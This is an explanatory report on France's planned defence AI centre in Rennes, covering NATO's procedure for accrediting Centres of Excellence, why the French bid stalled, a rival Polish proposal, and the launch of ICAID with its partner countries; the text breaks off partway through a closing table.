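# The planned NATO Centre of Excellence for artificial intelligence in Rennes

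## What is a NATO Centre of Excellence, and how is one approved?

The French newsletter La Lettre reported in October 2026 that France had won British, German and Italian support for a NATO Centre of Excellence for defence AI in Rennes, which would open in 2027 if NATO approved it by Christmas (*Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany*, 2026). By 12 November, NATO had paused the creation of new centres, and France had announced that it would go ahead anyway with an International Center for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (ICAID), for which it still wants NATO accreditation (*Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense*, Le Monde Informatique, 2026). Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden have since said they intend to join, but the United Kingdom is not on that list (*Fünf EU-Länder planen Zentrum für KI in der Verteidigung*, onvista, 2026).

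NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European countries, has 30 Centres of Excellence. Each is an expert body on one military subject, such as cyber defence (Tallinn), military medicine (Budapest) or mountain warfare (Poljče, Slovenia). One or more countries set up, staff and fund a centre. NATO then accredits it, formally recognising it as a source of expertise in its subject. France already hosts two, one for air operations in Lyon and one for space in Toulouse. None of the centres listed in NATO's *Centres of Excellence*, updated in May 2026, specialises in artificial intelligence.

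The model grew out of NATO's reorganisation after its 2002 summit in Prague. One of the alliance's two top commands, Allied Command Atlantic, became Allied Command Transformation. This command, based in Norfolk, Virginia, prepares the alliance's forces, doctrine and training for the future. The Military Committee, where the members' chiefs of defence or their representatives meet, settled the concept for the centres in December 2003, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO-Accredited Centres of Excellence 2026 Catalogue* (2026). The first accreditation followed in June 2005, for an air power centre in Kalkar, Germany. NATO had accredited 24 of today's 30 centres by the end of 2015, and the pace has slowed since.

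### Accredited, but not under command

NATO Allied Command Transformation describes an accredited centre as having one foot within NATO and one foot outside it. The centre is part of a wider framework that helps the alliance function, but it is outside the NATO Command Structure, the hierarchy of headquarters under the alliance's two supreme commanders (one for operations, in Europe, and one for transformation, in Norfolk). The Supreme Allied Commander Transformation coordinates the centres but has no authority to command them, so NATO can only make requests of them.

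A NATO headquarters requests support from a centre through an online tool, normally before June if it wants the work done the following year. The centre checks whether it has the expertise and the people. If requests compete, the Norfolk headquarters ranks them. The Steering Committee, made up of representatives of the centre's sponsoring countries, then accepts or rejects each request and adds those it accepts to the centre's programme of work for the year. The committee considers NATO's requests alongside those that the sponsoring countries and other bodies have sent directly, as NATO Allied Command Transformation explains.

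The Military Committee's policy on the centres (MC 0685) says that an accredited centre should give priority to NATO's requests and serve as the command structure's main adviser in its field. It should do so only within the resources that the Steering Committee releases, so the countries that fund the centre ultimately decide how much it does for NATO.

NATO keeps some control through accreditation, since a centre has to continue meeting the criteria. Allied Command Transformation reassesses the centres periodically and carried out eleven assessments in 2025, mostly through visits. Because NATO's control is weak, the centres can deal more freely with companies, universities and other international organisations than a headquarters could, and the command encourages them to do so.

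### What the centres do, and under which rules

To qualify, a body must show expertise in four fields of work, which NATO calls pillars. The examples here come from the catalogue and from NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO-accredited Centres of Excellence Bring Expertise to NATO Headquarters* (2026).

- Concept development and experimentation means working out new ways of operating and trying them. The cold weather centre in Elverum, Norway, has launched an Arctic test area where forces can try uncrewed systems and autonomous sensors in sub-zero terrain.
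- Doctrine and standards are the common texts and technical norms that let forces from different countries work together. The centre for civil-military cooperation in The Hague looks after the allied doctrine on that subject, and the military engineering centre in Ingolstadt, Germany, is contributing to an adapter that would make different countries' floating bridges more compatible.
- Education, training, exercises and evaluation take up much of the centres' time. The one in Lyon held more than 32 training events in its last reporting year, for around 700 students.
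- Analysis and lessons learned covers the collection of experience from operations and exercises. The Hague centre, for instance, gathers observations from the war in Ukraine.

For 2025, the catalogue lists more than 150 NATO-approved courses, nearly 20,000 people trained in a year and over 300 projects on concepts and experiments across the whole network. The centres are also responsible for keeping 42 allied publications up to date. The training figure is an average of about 660 people per centre, so Lyon is close to typical. The command publishes the catalogue partly to promote the centres, and the totals count activity without measuring how much the courses and publications improve allied forces' performance.

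The two most important rules for a new applicant are that a centre must cost NATO nothing and must not duplicate what the alliance already has. A centre must also follow NATO's procedures, doctrine and standards, and open its activities to all members. *Our basis*, from the centre for operations in confined and shallow waters (COE CSW) in Kiel, Germany, adds that a country may not staff a centre at the expense of posts it must fill at NATO's own headquarters.

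Allied Command Transformation enforces the ban on duplication at the application stage. According to its *NATO Centres of Excellence* (2026), it examines whether a proposed centre fills a genuine need and whether NATO or another centre already covers the subject. Artificial intelligence is harder to separate from other subjects than mountain warfare is, because nearly every existing centre could use it in its own field. The Lyon centre has already built a tool that automates the planning of air-to-air refuelling, and there are centres for modelling and simulation in Rome and for command and control in Utrecht. An AI centre would probably have to justify itself by addressing needs that these centres share but none of them covers, such as common methods for testing AI systems.

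### Who pays and who votes

The country that offers a centre to NATO is its framework nation. It develops the concept, provides the building and supplies much of the staff. A centre usually has one framework nation, though Germany and the Netherlands share the role in The Hague. Other NATO members can join as sponsoring nations. They contribute money and send staff whose salaries they keep paying, and in return they get a seat and a vote on the Steering Committee.

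Countries outside NATO can take part as contributing partners by providing money or a useful service. They can contribute ideas to a centre's work and use its results, but they have no vote. Each centre sets the terms case by case, taking security into account.

A country can also become a sponsor after a centre has opened. According to COE CSW, the framework nation then informs Allied Command Transformation and seeks the agreement of all the other sponsors, because the new sponsor will vote alongside them. Founding members therefore have some control over who joins later, which is one reason for an interested country to join at the start.

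The sponsors pay for the centres' buildings, operation and maintenance, and NATO's common budget can contribute only by exception. This makes the centres inexpensive for the alliance but vulnerable if one government changes its mind. The United States has withdrawn as framework nation of the centre for joint operations from the sea in Norfolk. NATO Allied Command Transformation expected that centre to become unable to operate in mid-2026 and has set its formal closure for late 2027. La Lettre reported in October that the Utrecht centre is also due to close. Both were still among the 30 centres in the spring of 2026, so the network is about to shrink unless new centres replace them.

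### From offer to accreditation

Inside the Norfolk headquarters the procedure has nine formal steps. The main ones are public, and they begin with a government.

A NATO member formally presents its offer to the chair of the Military Committee. It may do so in response to a list of wanted subjects endorsed by the committee, or on its own initiative. Allied Command Transformation worked with NATO's operational headquarters and the defence investment staff in Brussels to draw up a list of areas for possible future centres, as guidance for countries considering an offer.

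The Supreme Allied Commander Transformation then advises the committee, after coordinating with the Supreme Allied Commander Europe. Under the policy, the committee may act on that advice by accepting the offer and instructing Allied Command Transformation to proceed, but no country has a right to acceptance, however well it has prepared. In practice, the framework nation does much of the preparation earlier, working through its proposal with the command's staff in Norfolk.

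Two founding agreements follow, both memoranda of understanding. In the operational memorandum, the participating countries agree on how they will run, staff and finance the centre. The framework nation drafts it, presents the project to other members and negotiates with the interested ones. The functional memorandum, between these countries and Allied Command Transformation, governs the centre's relationship with NATO.

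The centre can now apply for accreditation. Allied Command Transformation turns the Military Committee's general criteria, some mandatory and others "highly desirable", into a checklist for that centre and sends a team to assess it on site. If the assessment is favourable, the Military Committee endorses the accreditation and passes it to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, for approval. A centre may not call itself NATO-accredited until the Council has approved it. The last signatures can follow the Council's decision, and COE CSW regards the process as final only once all parties have signed both memoranda.

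After accreditation, the Council may separately grant the centre international status under the Paris Protocol, a 1952 agreement on the legal position of allied military headquarters. This status gives the centre certain privileges and immunities in the host country.

The rules are under revision. The present policy dates from 2020 and the criteria from 2022. In 2025 Allied Command Transformation led a review that merged the two into a new text, MC 0685/1, but not all members had agreed to it when the 2026 catalogue came out, and the older documents stayed in force. According to EconoTimes' *France Seeks NATO Recognition for Planned Rennes Defense AI Center* (2026), which draws on Euronews, NATO paused new centres while it reviewed its policy. This is very likely the same review, though neither EconoTimes nor the catalogue links the two.

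### Where one member can block a centre

The North Atlantic Council and the Military Committee both decide by consensus, so a majority cannot outvote a reluctant member. They can reach consensus without a meeting or a show of hands through what NATO calls the silence procedure, in which members receive a text with a deadline and it passes if nobody objects in time. The Military Committee approved the alliance's policy on education, training and exercises this way on 15 December 2022, according to NATO (2023), and then forwarded it to the Council.

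A single member can therefore stop a centre when the Military Committee considers the offer, when the Committee considers the accreditation, or when the Council does. It can also allow the accreditation but refuse the status under the Paris Protocol. The objecting country need not be a sponsor or plan to become one. Support from Britain, Germany and Italy was valuable to France because they could help pay for and staff a centre, but every other member still had to consent.

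The revision of the policy may have given governments another way to delay candidates. If the pause lasts until all members agree on the new text, a government that withholds its agreement would delay every candidate without having to object to any of them.

A NATO member can veto a centre's accreditation but cannot prevent the centre from existing, because the operational memorandum is an agreement among countries, which need nobody's permission to found and pay for a common institution. A veto denies the centre the NATO name, a regular place in the system of requests and the chance of Paris Protocol status.

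### The Space centre in Toulouse

The most recent French-led centre, the NATO Space COE, completed the whole procedure. According to the centre, the Military Committee selected France on 29 January 2021 as framework nation for a centre on military space operations. France then held two founding conferences. The first, in November 2021, lasted three days and produced a common concept. At the second, in Toulouse in March 2022, the participants worked on the final texts of the concept and the memorandum and divided up the posts.

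Ten months later, on 18 January 2023, the head of the French Air and Space Force and representatives of 14 other countries signed the operational memorandum in Paris. Difesa Online's *SPACE* reported at the time that the memorandum covers the centre's running, financing, personnel, infrastructure and support, and that a team from Allied Command Transformation would later carry out an assessment. In May 2023, before it had any accreditation, the centre chaired a preparatory conference on space training for the alliance.

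The North Atlantic Council accredited the NATO Space Centre of Excellence on 14 July 2023 as NATO's 29th Centre of Excellence. A signing ceremony between France and the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation was tentatively planned for that autumn, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Lift-off, NATO Launches New Space Centre of Excellence* (2023). NATO had 31 members in July 2023 and the centre had 15 sponsors, so more than half of the governments that had to consent, including the United States, were not contributing to it. The United States and Canada have since begun negotiating to become sponsors, and Australia is seeking to become a contributing partner, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Space Centre of Excellence Reaches Full Operational Capability* (2026).

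The centre was still incomplete after accreditation. It became custodian of NATO's doctrine for space operations in April 2024, but its division for analysis and lessons learned, one of its four pillars, got its first member only in early 2025. In September 2025 the centre had 33 of about fifty planned staff, according to NATO Space COE's *Building Space Expertise* (2025). They came from 12 countries, so at least three sponsors had nobody in Toulouse. Colonel Sylvain Debarre, then the director, credited the Paris Protocol with creating the conditions for international staff to come, so the legal status mattered in practice. France had expected full operational capability in 2025, but the centre declared it on 19 January 2026, when it opened its permanent building, according to NATO Space COE.

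The Toulouse centre received the Council's approval almost two and a half years after the Military Committee chose France in January 2021, and became fully operational nearly five years after that choice. Only the step from signing the memorandum to accreditation was short, at just under six months. The approval by Christmas that La Lettre reported for Rennes can therefore hardly have meant accreditation. As late as 13 November 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique, six allied countries had shown interest but none had officially committed, so the Council had no signed memorandum to act on. France was more likely waiting for the Military Committee to accept its offer, as it had for Toulouse.

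## How did the French bid proceed inside NATO, and why did it stall?

Most public information about the bid's progress within NATO comes from one newsletter, La Lettre. The French defence ministry has confirmed that it is creating a centre in Rennes and wants NATO to recognise it. NATO does not appear to have commented publicly on the bid, the foreign support for it or the American objections.

### The approval due in June

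In May 2026 La Lettre reported that Rennes would host NATO's future centre for artificial intelligence. *NATO chooses France for AI*, on the Polish defence news site Defence24, relayed that the centre would have around 50 staff and that NATO's members would formally approve it in early June. The staff figure is close to the number of posts planned for the Space centre in Toulouse.

Defence24 cites only La Lettre, and its headline overstates what its text reports, since members had yet to approve the centre. The "selection" of Rennes could mean that Paris had picked the city, or that the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation, Admiral Pierre Vandier, had advised the Military Committee in France's favour. Vandier is French, but he serves the alliance in this post, and the committee need not follow his advice.

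Defence24 gives no date for the French offer. France had probably begun its preparations by 2025, since much of that work comes before the Military Committee's decision. It is unlikely to have started much earlier, because AMIAD, the French defence ministry's artificial intelligence agency and the body behind the project, dates only from May 2024.

The June approval did not come. La Lettre's *Otan : Paris obtient les soutiens de Londres et Berlin* (2026), published on 22 October, still described NATO's decision as pending.

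Even if the decision had come on time, it would probably have been only the Military Committee's acceptance of the French offer. A centre opening in Rennes in 2027 would therefore almost certainly have started work without accreditation, as the Toulouse centre did.

### British, German and Italian support

According to La Lettre's October report, General Cyril Carcy and Bertrand Rondepierre won the backing of London, Berlin and Rome. Carcy is France's military representative to NATO and speaks for the French chief of defence in the Military Committee, which had to accept the offer. Rondepierre directs AMIAD and presumably explained what the centre would do. The newsletter expected NATO to approve the centre by Christmas and still gave 2027 as the opening date.

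This backing removed three possible objectors and gave France partners who could argue its case to the other 28 members, but any of those members could still have stopped the bid.

No country, including those that supported the bid, had made a commitment by mid-November. Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden have since announced that they will join, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France* (2026), which carried a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. The announcement supports La Lettre's account of the German and Italian positions, but that account is still the only evidence of the British one. The British government may have favoured a NATO centre and be less interested in one outside the alliance, or it may not have decided yet.

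### American resistance

La Lettre also mentions "early US resistance" to the centre. The word "early" suggests that Washington had softened its position by October, though not necessarily that it had consented. The resistance might explain why NATO missed the June date, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

The United States does not appear to have explained its objections publicly. It may be reluctant to support the centres in general, since it has withdrawn as framework nation of the one in Norfolk. Hostility to French leadership is a less likely reason, because the United States has been negotiating to become a sponsor of the French-led centre in Toulouse.

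The objection may instead have been to the centre's subject, AI. European forces rely on American companies such as Palantir for much of their AI-enabled military software, according to a Reuters report that EconoTimes summarised. Defence24 expected the Rennes centre to strengthen the French argument that Europe needs its own defence technology base. An American government could reasonably worry about a French-led centre advising NATO on how to test and use such software. This is conjecture, and concern about duplication would explain the resistance equally well.

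### A pause without a date

On 12 November the ministry presented the centre under its new name, ICAID. It still aimed for NATO recognition, according to Euronews' *France to spearhead new AI defence resilience centre with partner nations* (2026). By then NATO had paused the creation of new centres. EconoTimes and Le Monde Informatique report the pause, but neither gives its date or names the body that decided on it.

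If La Lettre was up to date on 22 October, the pause began in the three weeks before the ministry's announcement. But it may well have begun earlier, because the ministry had invited representatives of 22 countries to a conference in Rennes on 19 and 20 November and can hardly have organised that in three weeks. French officials may have known in October that the NATO route could close. Or they may have planned the meeting as a founding conference for a NATO centre, like the one for Toulouse in November 2021, and then changed its purpose.

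Who made the decision is even less clear. The Military Committee seems the most likely, because it handles offers of new centres and ordered the policy review. But France has a seat on the committee and could have blocked a formal decision to freeze new centres. France may have accepted the pause because it applied to every proposed centre and left the French offer open for later. Or the members may have made no formal decision and failed to agree on considering new offers during the review.

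### The stalled policy

The policy review is the only reason reported for the pause. It seems very likely that this review is the revision that produced the draft MC 0685/1. If so, it had run into trouble well before November. The 2026 catalogue by NATO Allied Command Transformation says in one place that the draft is awaiting the Military Committee's final approval. In another, it says that the members have yet to agree fully on the text, which remains "until further notice" with the International Military Staff, the body that supports the committee in Brussels. The second description points to a disagreement with no deadline for resolving it. Once the committee agrees, the North Atlantic Council must also approve the text, so a member could hold it up at either stage.

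The draft was therefore probably already stuck when the June date passed, and the review may account for both delays.

Yet NATO could have continued to assess candidates during the review, because the old rules were still in force. The catalogue lists the development and accreditation of new centres among the Norfolk staff's key responsibilities, which suggests that the pause came later or that the staff did not yet regard the delay as a pause. Some governments may have preferred to wait because the new policy could change what NATO requires of a centre. The catalogue does not specify the points in dispute.

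In his foreword to the catalogue, Admiral Vandier announces a renewed focus on "rationalizing resources" and encourages existing centres to exchange products and research with others in related fields to avoid duplication. He does not call for fewer centres, and their number is growing, according to the catalogue. Still, a command trying to reduce overlap would have reason to look closely at a centre for AI.

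### The reported closure in Utrecht

In a report that remains unconfirmed, La Lettre says that NATO is reducing the number of its centres and that the one for command and control in Utrecht is set to close. The centre's account of its steering board meeting on 9 April 2026 does not mention a closure. According to NATO C2COE (2026), representatives of all three sponsors, the Netherlands, Türkiye and the United States, attended and discussed current activities, challenges and opportunities. The sponsors may have decided on the closure later, or the centre may have left it out of a short public notice.

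The word "pruning" may also overstate NATO's role, since the sponsors decide whether to keep a centre running. The Utrecht centre has so few sponsors that losing any one of them could endanger it, although there is no evidence that one has left.

If the Utrecht centre closed, France could more easily argue that its proposal for Rennes duplicated nothing. The Utrecht centre's field overlaps with military AI, since much of that technology is used to process information for commanders. But the closure would also give sceptical governments a reason to ask why NATO should add a centre while its members were giving up existing ones.

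### Why the bid stalled

The policy review is the best-supported explanation for the stall. Press reports back it, and the catalogue documents a disagreement that had begun before the pause became public. American resistance may have contributed, but no evidence shows that Washington delayed either the new policy or the French offer.

Waiting for the review to end would have put the 2027 opening at risk, because the new policy had no deadline, and interested countries might have turned to other projects. By going ahead outside the framework, France kept its opening date, which Reuters put at summer 2027, according to EconoTimes. It gave up little that it could have had by then, since accreditation was years away anyway. While the pause lasts, NATO also cannot accept a competing offer, including one based on the centre that Polish experts have proposed.

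## Why did Polish experts propose a rival centre?

The idea of a Polish centre came from the SET Foundation (Fundacja SET), a Warsaw think tank that works on security, energy and technology. On 29 June 2026, the foundation and fifteen other organisations presented the idea at the Presidential Palace to the National Security Bureau, which advises the Polish president on security. They wanted Poland to start lobbying to host a NATO Centre of Excellence for AI at the alliance's summit in Ankara eight days later.

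The Polish experts knew their proposal came late. In May Defence24 had already relayed the report that Rennes would get the centre, and according to its article *Poland will fight for NATO AI*, France had been working on its bid since 2025. The day after the meeting, Fundacja SET published a communiqué, *Centrum Doskonałości NATO ds. AI* (2026), in which the foundation's president, Wojciech Dąbrowski, acknowledges the French initiative and says the meeting covered the arguments for making Poland the framework nation instead.

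### Who was behind the proposal

Karolina Grenda, a retired colonel with a doctorate, came up with the concept and became its main public advocate. Her co-author, Tomasz Zdzikot, chairs the foundation's council and is deputy chair of a security and defence council attached to the president. The other fifteen organisations were mostly think tanks, cybersecurity associations and economic institutes, among them the Kościuszko Institute and the Defence Institute. None of the organisations was a university, company or government body.

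The proposal therefore had an advocate close to President Karol Nawrocki, and the head of the bureau, Bartosz Grodecki, attended the meeting in person. But the bureau only advises, and the defence ministry is part of the government of Prime Minister Donald Tusk, from the opposing political camp. Defence24 called the bid a test of whether the president and the government could act together.

Grenda made her fullest case shortly before the summit in *Poland should fight to become a host nation for NATO AI Centre*, an interview by Aleksander Olech on Defence24's website. He asked whether Nawrocki and Tusk would work together on the project. She said she could not predict that, and warned that allies might read a lack of coherence as a lack of determination.

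### The case for Poland

Grenda noted that NATO had no centre for AI and argued that nobody in the alliance was responsible for the subject as a whole, from doctrine and testing standards to certification. That argument would equally support a centre in France, so her case for Poland depended on what the country would bring as host. She said no other country combines Poland's talent, defence spending, experience of running centres and place on NATO's eastern flank.

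That is true, but only because one of the four is "the highest defence spending in all of NATO", which only one country can have. She put Polish spending at 4.3% of GDP in 2025, or about €38 billion. Defence24 gives the same percentage, which fits the €38 billion figure because Poland's economy is about €880 billion. The ranking must refer to share of GDP, because the United States, Germany, Britain and France all spend more in absolute terms. Radio Warszawa, which also interviewed Grenda, reported more cautiously that Poland is among the members that spend the largest share.

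Either way, the figure is better evidence of political commitment than of fitness to run this centre, because any large ally could afford a body of around fifty people.

The two candidates are also evenly matched in hosting experience, with two centres each. Poland has the counter-intelligence centre in Kraków, which it runs with Slovakia, and the military police centre in Bydgoszcz. France took its centre in Toulouse through the whole procedure as recently as 2023.

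As evidence of Polish talent, Grenda cited the International Mathematical Olympiad, a win in a hackathon run by Allied Command Transformation, and Polish teams' results in Locked Shields, a large cyber-defence exercise that the Tallinn centre organises. She added that graduates of Polish technical universities had helped build OpenAI, ElevenLabs and DeepL. These are good signs of ability in mathematics and cyber defence, but little evidence of ability in military AI. She told Radio Warszawa that a centre might draw some of the Poles who work for international technology firms into projects at home, conceding that much of the talent is employed elsewhere. Another Polish think tank, the Pulaski Foundation, has called France the European frontrunner in AI and written that Poland "has yet to fully seize its opportunities".

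Two further statistics in the interview are weaker and have little bearing on where NATO should test military systems. Grenda said that nearly 70% of Poles regularly use AI tools, the highest share in Central and Eastern Europe, but she named no survey. She also cited the foundation's own research, in which 85% of Polish lawyers either used AI professionally or planned to within a year, but that figure doesn't separate current users from prospective ones.

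### Experience from Ukraine

The most distinctive part of the case was Poland's position on the eastern flank. Grenda said Poland has almost real-time access, through personal, diplomatic and military contacts, to what Ukraine has learned about AI in combat. She mentioned drones that navigate with AI, image recognition that helps find targets, and algorithms that support commanders. She said Russia, Belarus and China have also targeted Poland with automated influence operations and searched its computer systems for weak points. A Polish centre could turn this experience into knowledge of how AI systems perform and fail in a real war.

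This is a serious argument, because tests on a range cannot fully reproduce an enemy who jams, deceives and adapts. Grenda did not give an example of data that Poland holds and other allies lack, but Poland hosts the NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC) in Bydgoszcz, which is a reason to believe it has such access. Shortly before JATEC opened, 112.ua's *A NATO-Ukraine center for combat analysis will be opened in Poland* put its staff at 70, including 20 Ukrainians. The article relays an interview that Admiral Vandier gave to Politico, and it gets his name wrong.

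But JATEC also weakens the argument. Its purpose is to let Ukrainians and allies analyse the war together and adapt the lessons for the whole alliance, so NATO does not need a second institution in Poland to learn them. A centre in Rennes could request JATEC's findings or send people to JATEC. Poland would still have the advantages of proximity and its informal contacts, which are hard to measure from outside.

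The proposal's supporters took Estonia as their model. After the cyberattacks of 2007, Estonia used its own experience to make Tallinn the best-known place in NATO for cyber defence, and they wanted Poland to do the same for AI. But Estonia built its reputation on attacks it had suffered itself, while much of the experience Poland would offer is Ukraine's.

Supporters were open about the national benefits. Grenda said the aim was influence, with prestige as a by-product. She argued that the framework nation helps to write the standards that others later adopt, and that Polish methods and experts would enter this process early. She also expected links with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. Mariusz Nogaj, a retired colonel who used to direct the Kraków centre, supported the idea but told Defence24 that unless decision-makers were fully engaged and defined Polish interests clearly,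 Poland would get "another prestigious institution that we pay for, while others draw the benefits".

### What Warsaw had to do

Grenda set out four steps for the Polish authorities. They had to

- choose a site, preferably in a well-connected university city with a strong technological base, and draw up an institutional concept;
- assemble sponsoring nations, starting with the eastern flank and the Bucharest Nine (a group of nine NATO members from the Baltic to the Black Sea), and with the United States and Britain;
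- define the centre's mission so that it matched NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024;
- submit a formal offer to the chair of the Military Committee.

Before any of this, Grenda said, there had to be a political decision in Warsaw. Dąbrowski described much the same sequence, but said the offer would go to Allied Command Transformation. Only Grenda's version fits NATO's procedure. She also told Radio Warszawa that presenting the idea did not in itself start the process of creating a centre.

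At the end of June, the Polish proposal had no site, budget or partner countries, while France had a city, a lead agency and a place in NATO's procedure. By October, if La Lettre is right, France also had the support of Britain, one of the two large allies Grenda had hoped to recruit.

### The charge of overlap

Grenda conceded that France was further along and that NATO might approve its centre fairly quickly. She called this the French concept's one real advantage, though she also mentioned Rennes's existing military digital infrastructure and said that French experience of digitalisation was valuable. She objected to the French centre's mandate, telling Olech that it "largely overlaps with the tasks of existing centres" for command and cyber defence, which would leave NATO with duplication and blurred responsibilities. The Polish centre would have a precise mandate and deal with AI itself.

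NATO bars centres from duplicating one another, so this claim, if true, could have ruled out the French offer. But Grenda had little evidence for it. She told Radio Warszawa that her information about the French project was unofficial and came from consultations with experts, because the Polish side had no access to the French documents.

The mission that France published in November does not support her claim. According to Le Monde Informatique, the Rennes centre will work on common methods for evaluating military AI, the conditions for deploying it, and making allies' tools work together. It will also collect experience from operations. The intended applications include image analysis, intelligence, logistics and decision support. Only decision support is close to the work of the command and control centre in Utrecht, which may be closing anyway. Cyber defence is not among the Rennes centre's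 stated tasks.

This is largely the mandate Grenda wanted for Poland. She asked for a body to handle testing, interoperability and lessons from the battlefield across all military domains, and she told Radio Warszawa that this "horizontal" view distinguished the Polish proposal from the French one. On the published evidence, the two proposals hardly differ in this respect.

France may have changed its plans between June and November. The mission it published is for a centre outside NATO. The offer it prepared for the alliance is not public and could have been closer to what Grenda had heard. Her charge is therefore unproven for the original bid and mostly wrong for the centre France is now setting up.

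Her own proposal was also more open to the objection than she acknowledged. It included countering hostile uses of AI such as automated disinformation, which the strategic communications centre in Riga would consider its own work, and finding vulnerabilities in AI systems, which is close to the work of the centre in Tallinn. Its analysis of the war in Ukraine would have overlapped with JATEC's work. Grenda answered that a dedicated centre would integrate this scattered work without duplicating it, but France could give the same answer. She also contrasted her centre's precise mandate with the French one, but that mandate did not exist yet, because defining the mission was the third step in her proposal.

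The Polish proposal was more ambitious than the French plan. Grenda complained that no institution is responsible for developing NATO's own AI models, independent of commercial suppliers from outside the alliance. WBJ's *Poland seeking strategic NATO center unlike anything elsewhere in the world* lists model development among the proposed Polish centre's tasks. The Rennes centre will not build AI services for the armed forces. This narrower plan is probably more realistic, because a Centre of Excellence normally has a few dozen staff and no budget for training large models.

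### France as a partner, or Poland as one

Grenda proposed a centre with Poland as framework nation and France as "a valued partner" that would contribute its technological expertise. As a NATO member, France could have joined as a sponsoring nation. She mentioned the Kraków centre as an example of countries pooling their skills in one institution.

France would apparently have gained little from this, since it would have given up the lead and a procedural head start for a vote in an institution that did not yet have a location. Defence24 favoured a Polish bid but expected the French to fight hard for theirs, and it discussed two fallbacks. In the first, Poland would create the centre with France. Tusk, who had signed the Treaty of Nancy on closer Franco-Polish cooperation, would have to persuade President Emmanuel Macron to include Poland. In the second, Poland would leave AI to France and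 offer NATO a centre for quantum technologies, a field that also has no centre. The pause on new centres now blocks the quantum proposal as well.

### No sign of an official bid

Neither the president, the government nor the defence ministry appears to have publicly adopted the proposal, and there is no public sign that Poland made NATO a formal offer or promoted the idea in Ankara. The closest thing to official support is a report in WBJ, drawing on the Polish business site wnp.pl, that early reactions from the National Security Bureau were "reportedly" positive, but WBJ quotes nobody from the bureau.

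This silence does not prove that the Polish government did nothing, since governments can sound out allies quietly and the date of the French offer is not public either. But the steps Grenda listed would have been difficult to hide for long. A search for sponsors means talking to many governments, and none has mentioned a Polish approach.

The rivalry existed mainly among experts and in the press. Defence24 still described a race in the autumn headlines on its *Artificial Intelligence* page. On 26 October it wrote that France was moving "ahead of Poland", and after Paris launched its own centre, it wrote that France was "leaving Poland behind".

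### Poland joins the French-led centre

By 20 November Poland was on the list of participants, according to an agency report on the Swiss news site Watson. The French defence ministry confirmed on 23 November that Poland was one of four countries that had "officially announced their intention to join" at the conference in Rennes, The Express Tribune reported. As far as is known, Poland had no rival bid to withdraw. Poland's role will depend on founding texts that the participants have yet to draft, so it is too early to call the centre the joint Franco-Polish creation proposed in Defence24.

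No Polish statement explaining the decision to join the Rennes centre appears to be public. The French ministry spoke of accelerating "AI readiness in support of operations", but that is the centre's purpose, not Poland's reason for joining. According to a Polish defence policy document on gov.pl, the Polish defence ministry will work with allies on AI, partly to reduce the cost of maintaining niche capabilities for developing and testing it. Joining the Rennes centre fits that policy, but so would hosting a centre in Poland. It is not publicly known who in Warsaw made the decision, or whether they considered the SET Foundation's proposal first.

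## What will the Rennes centre do without NATO accreditation, and which countries intend to join?

Poland and three other countries say they intend to join the centre, which has a timetable but no founding agreement yet. The French defence ministry presented it on 12 November 2026. Its notice for the briefing named Rear Admiral Vincent Sébastien, deputy director of AMIAD, as the speaker, according to EconoTimes. *La France lance un centre international de l’IA de défense à Rennes* (Boero, 2026) gave 20 November as the date of the official launch. The four governments declared their intention to join that day, but the centre was not legally established.

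### Tasks

ICAID is to bring together experts from several countries to work on how armed forces design, buy, deploy and evaluate AI. Le Monde Informatique reports that its first task is to build an international community around the subject. Members would share operational experience, spread good practice and try to anticipate how the technology will develop. The ministry says in a statement carried by The Express Tribune that the operational feedback should help AI tools meet practical needs.

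The more technical task is to develop common methods for evaluating AI systems and deciding when to deploy them. Suppose France has tested a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage, and a German unit in the same operation has to rely on the results. The German officers need to know which images the French testers used, how many vehicles the program missed, and whether it works in fog or snow. If the two countries test in different ways, the Germans can learn little from the French figures and have to repeat the tests or take the program on trust. A shared method would let one country use another's results.

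The centre is to complement the work of AMIAD, which already builds AI services for the French armed forces, and will not build such services itself. This keeps the centre affordable and avoids an argument among its members over whose software to develop. It also makes the relationship awkward, because AMIAD is setting up the centre and develops systems that the centre's methods could be used to judge. Partners have good reason to ask for a say in those methods, so that they do not favour French products. But people who write test methods benefit from working near engineers who build and deploy the systems.

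When the project was still a NATO bid, Defence24 expected it to support training, doctrine, interoperability and experimentation, which it called the classic role of such centres. The tasks reported in November include interoperability but neither courses nor doctrine. The ministry may not have gone into that much detail, and "good practice" could easily include teaching. But NATO requires an accredited centre to show expertise in both training and doctrine, so France will eventually have to add them if it still wants accreditation.

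### The map challenge

The only concrete example of this approach so far is a challenge held in Rennes from 12 to 14 November. Eight teams, three of them foreign, worked on ways to use military staff maps to improve logistics. According to Le Monde Informatique, the aim was to try different technical approaches on a real operational problem.

Staff maps are a sensible choice. A logistics officer planning a convoy has to find roads and bridges that can take the vehicles, and much of that information is on maps drawn for human readers. Software that extracts it could save hours of work. All allies also share the problem, since their forces have to move through one another's countries, and it is probably less sensitive than targeting or intelligence.

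The challenge only partly previews the centre's work. Giving several teams the same problem makes it possible to compare their methods, which is how evaluation starts. But the teams were building tools, which ICAID itself will not do. The scoring would have been the part closest to the centre's mission, but Le Monde Informatique does not report how the organisers did it. A map-reading tool that finds 95% of bridges could still miss one that a convoy depends on, and a common method would have to settle how much such an error counts.

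### Staff

ICAID should have at least 34 civilian and military staff, 17 of them French. In May, when the centre was still a candidate for NATO accreditation, the press reported around 50. The two figures may be consistent, since 34 is a minimum and 50 may have been a target.

If only the four declared partners join, they will have to fill the other 17 posts, or about four each. That is a substantial commitment, because AI specialists are few and armed forces compete with technology companies for them. Rennes would need about as many staff as the Space centre in Toulouse had in September 2025, but would draw them from fewer than half as many countries.

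Thirty-four people can write test protocols, run a few challenges a year and organise meetings, but they could not test every AI system that five armed forces buy. The members would have to do most of the testing themselves, using methods the centre helped develop.

### Which countries have committed to what

Press reports have variously said that countries back, are interested in, are planning or are joining the centre. These words refer to different steps, and only the last step in the table would be binding.

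| Step | Countries | When |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a NATO centre in Rennes | Germany, Italy, United Kingdom | Reported in October 2026 |
| Interest in ICAID | Six allied countries, not named | By 13 November |
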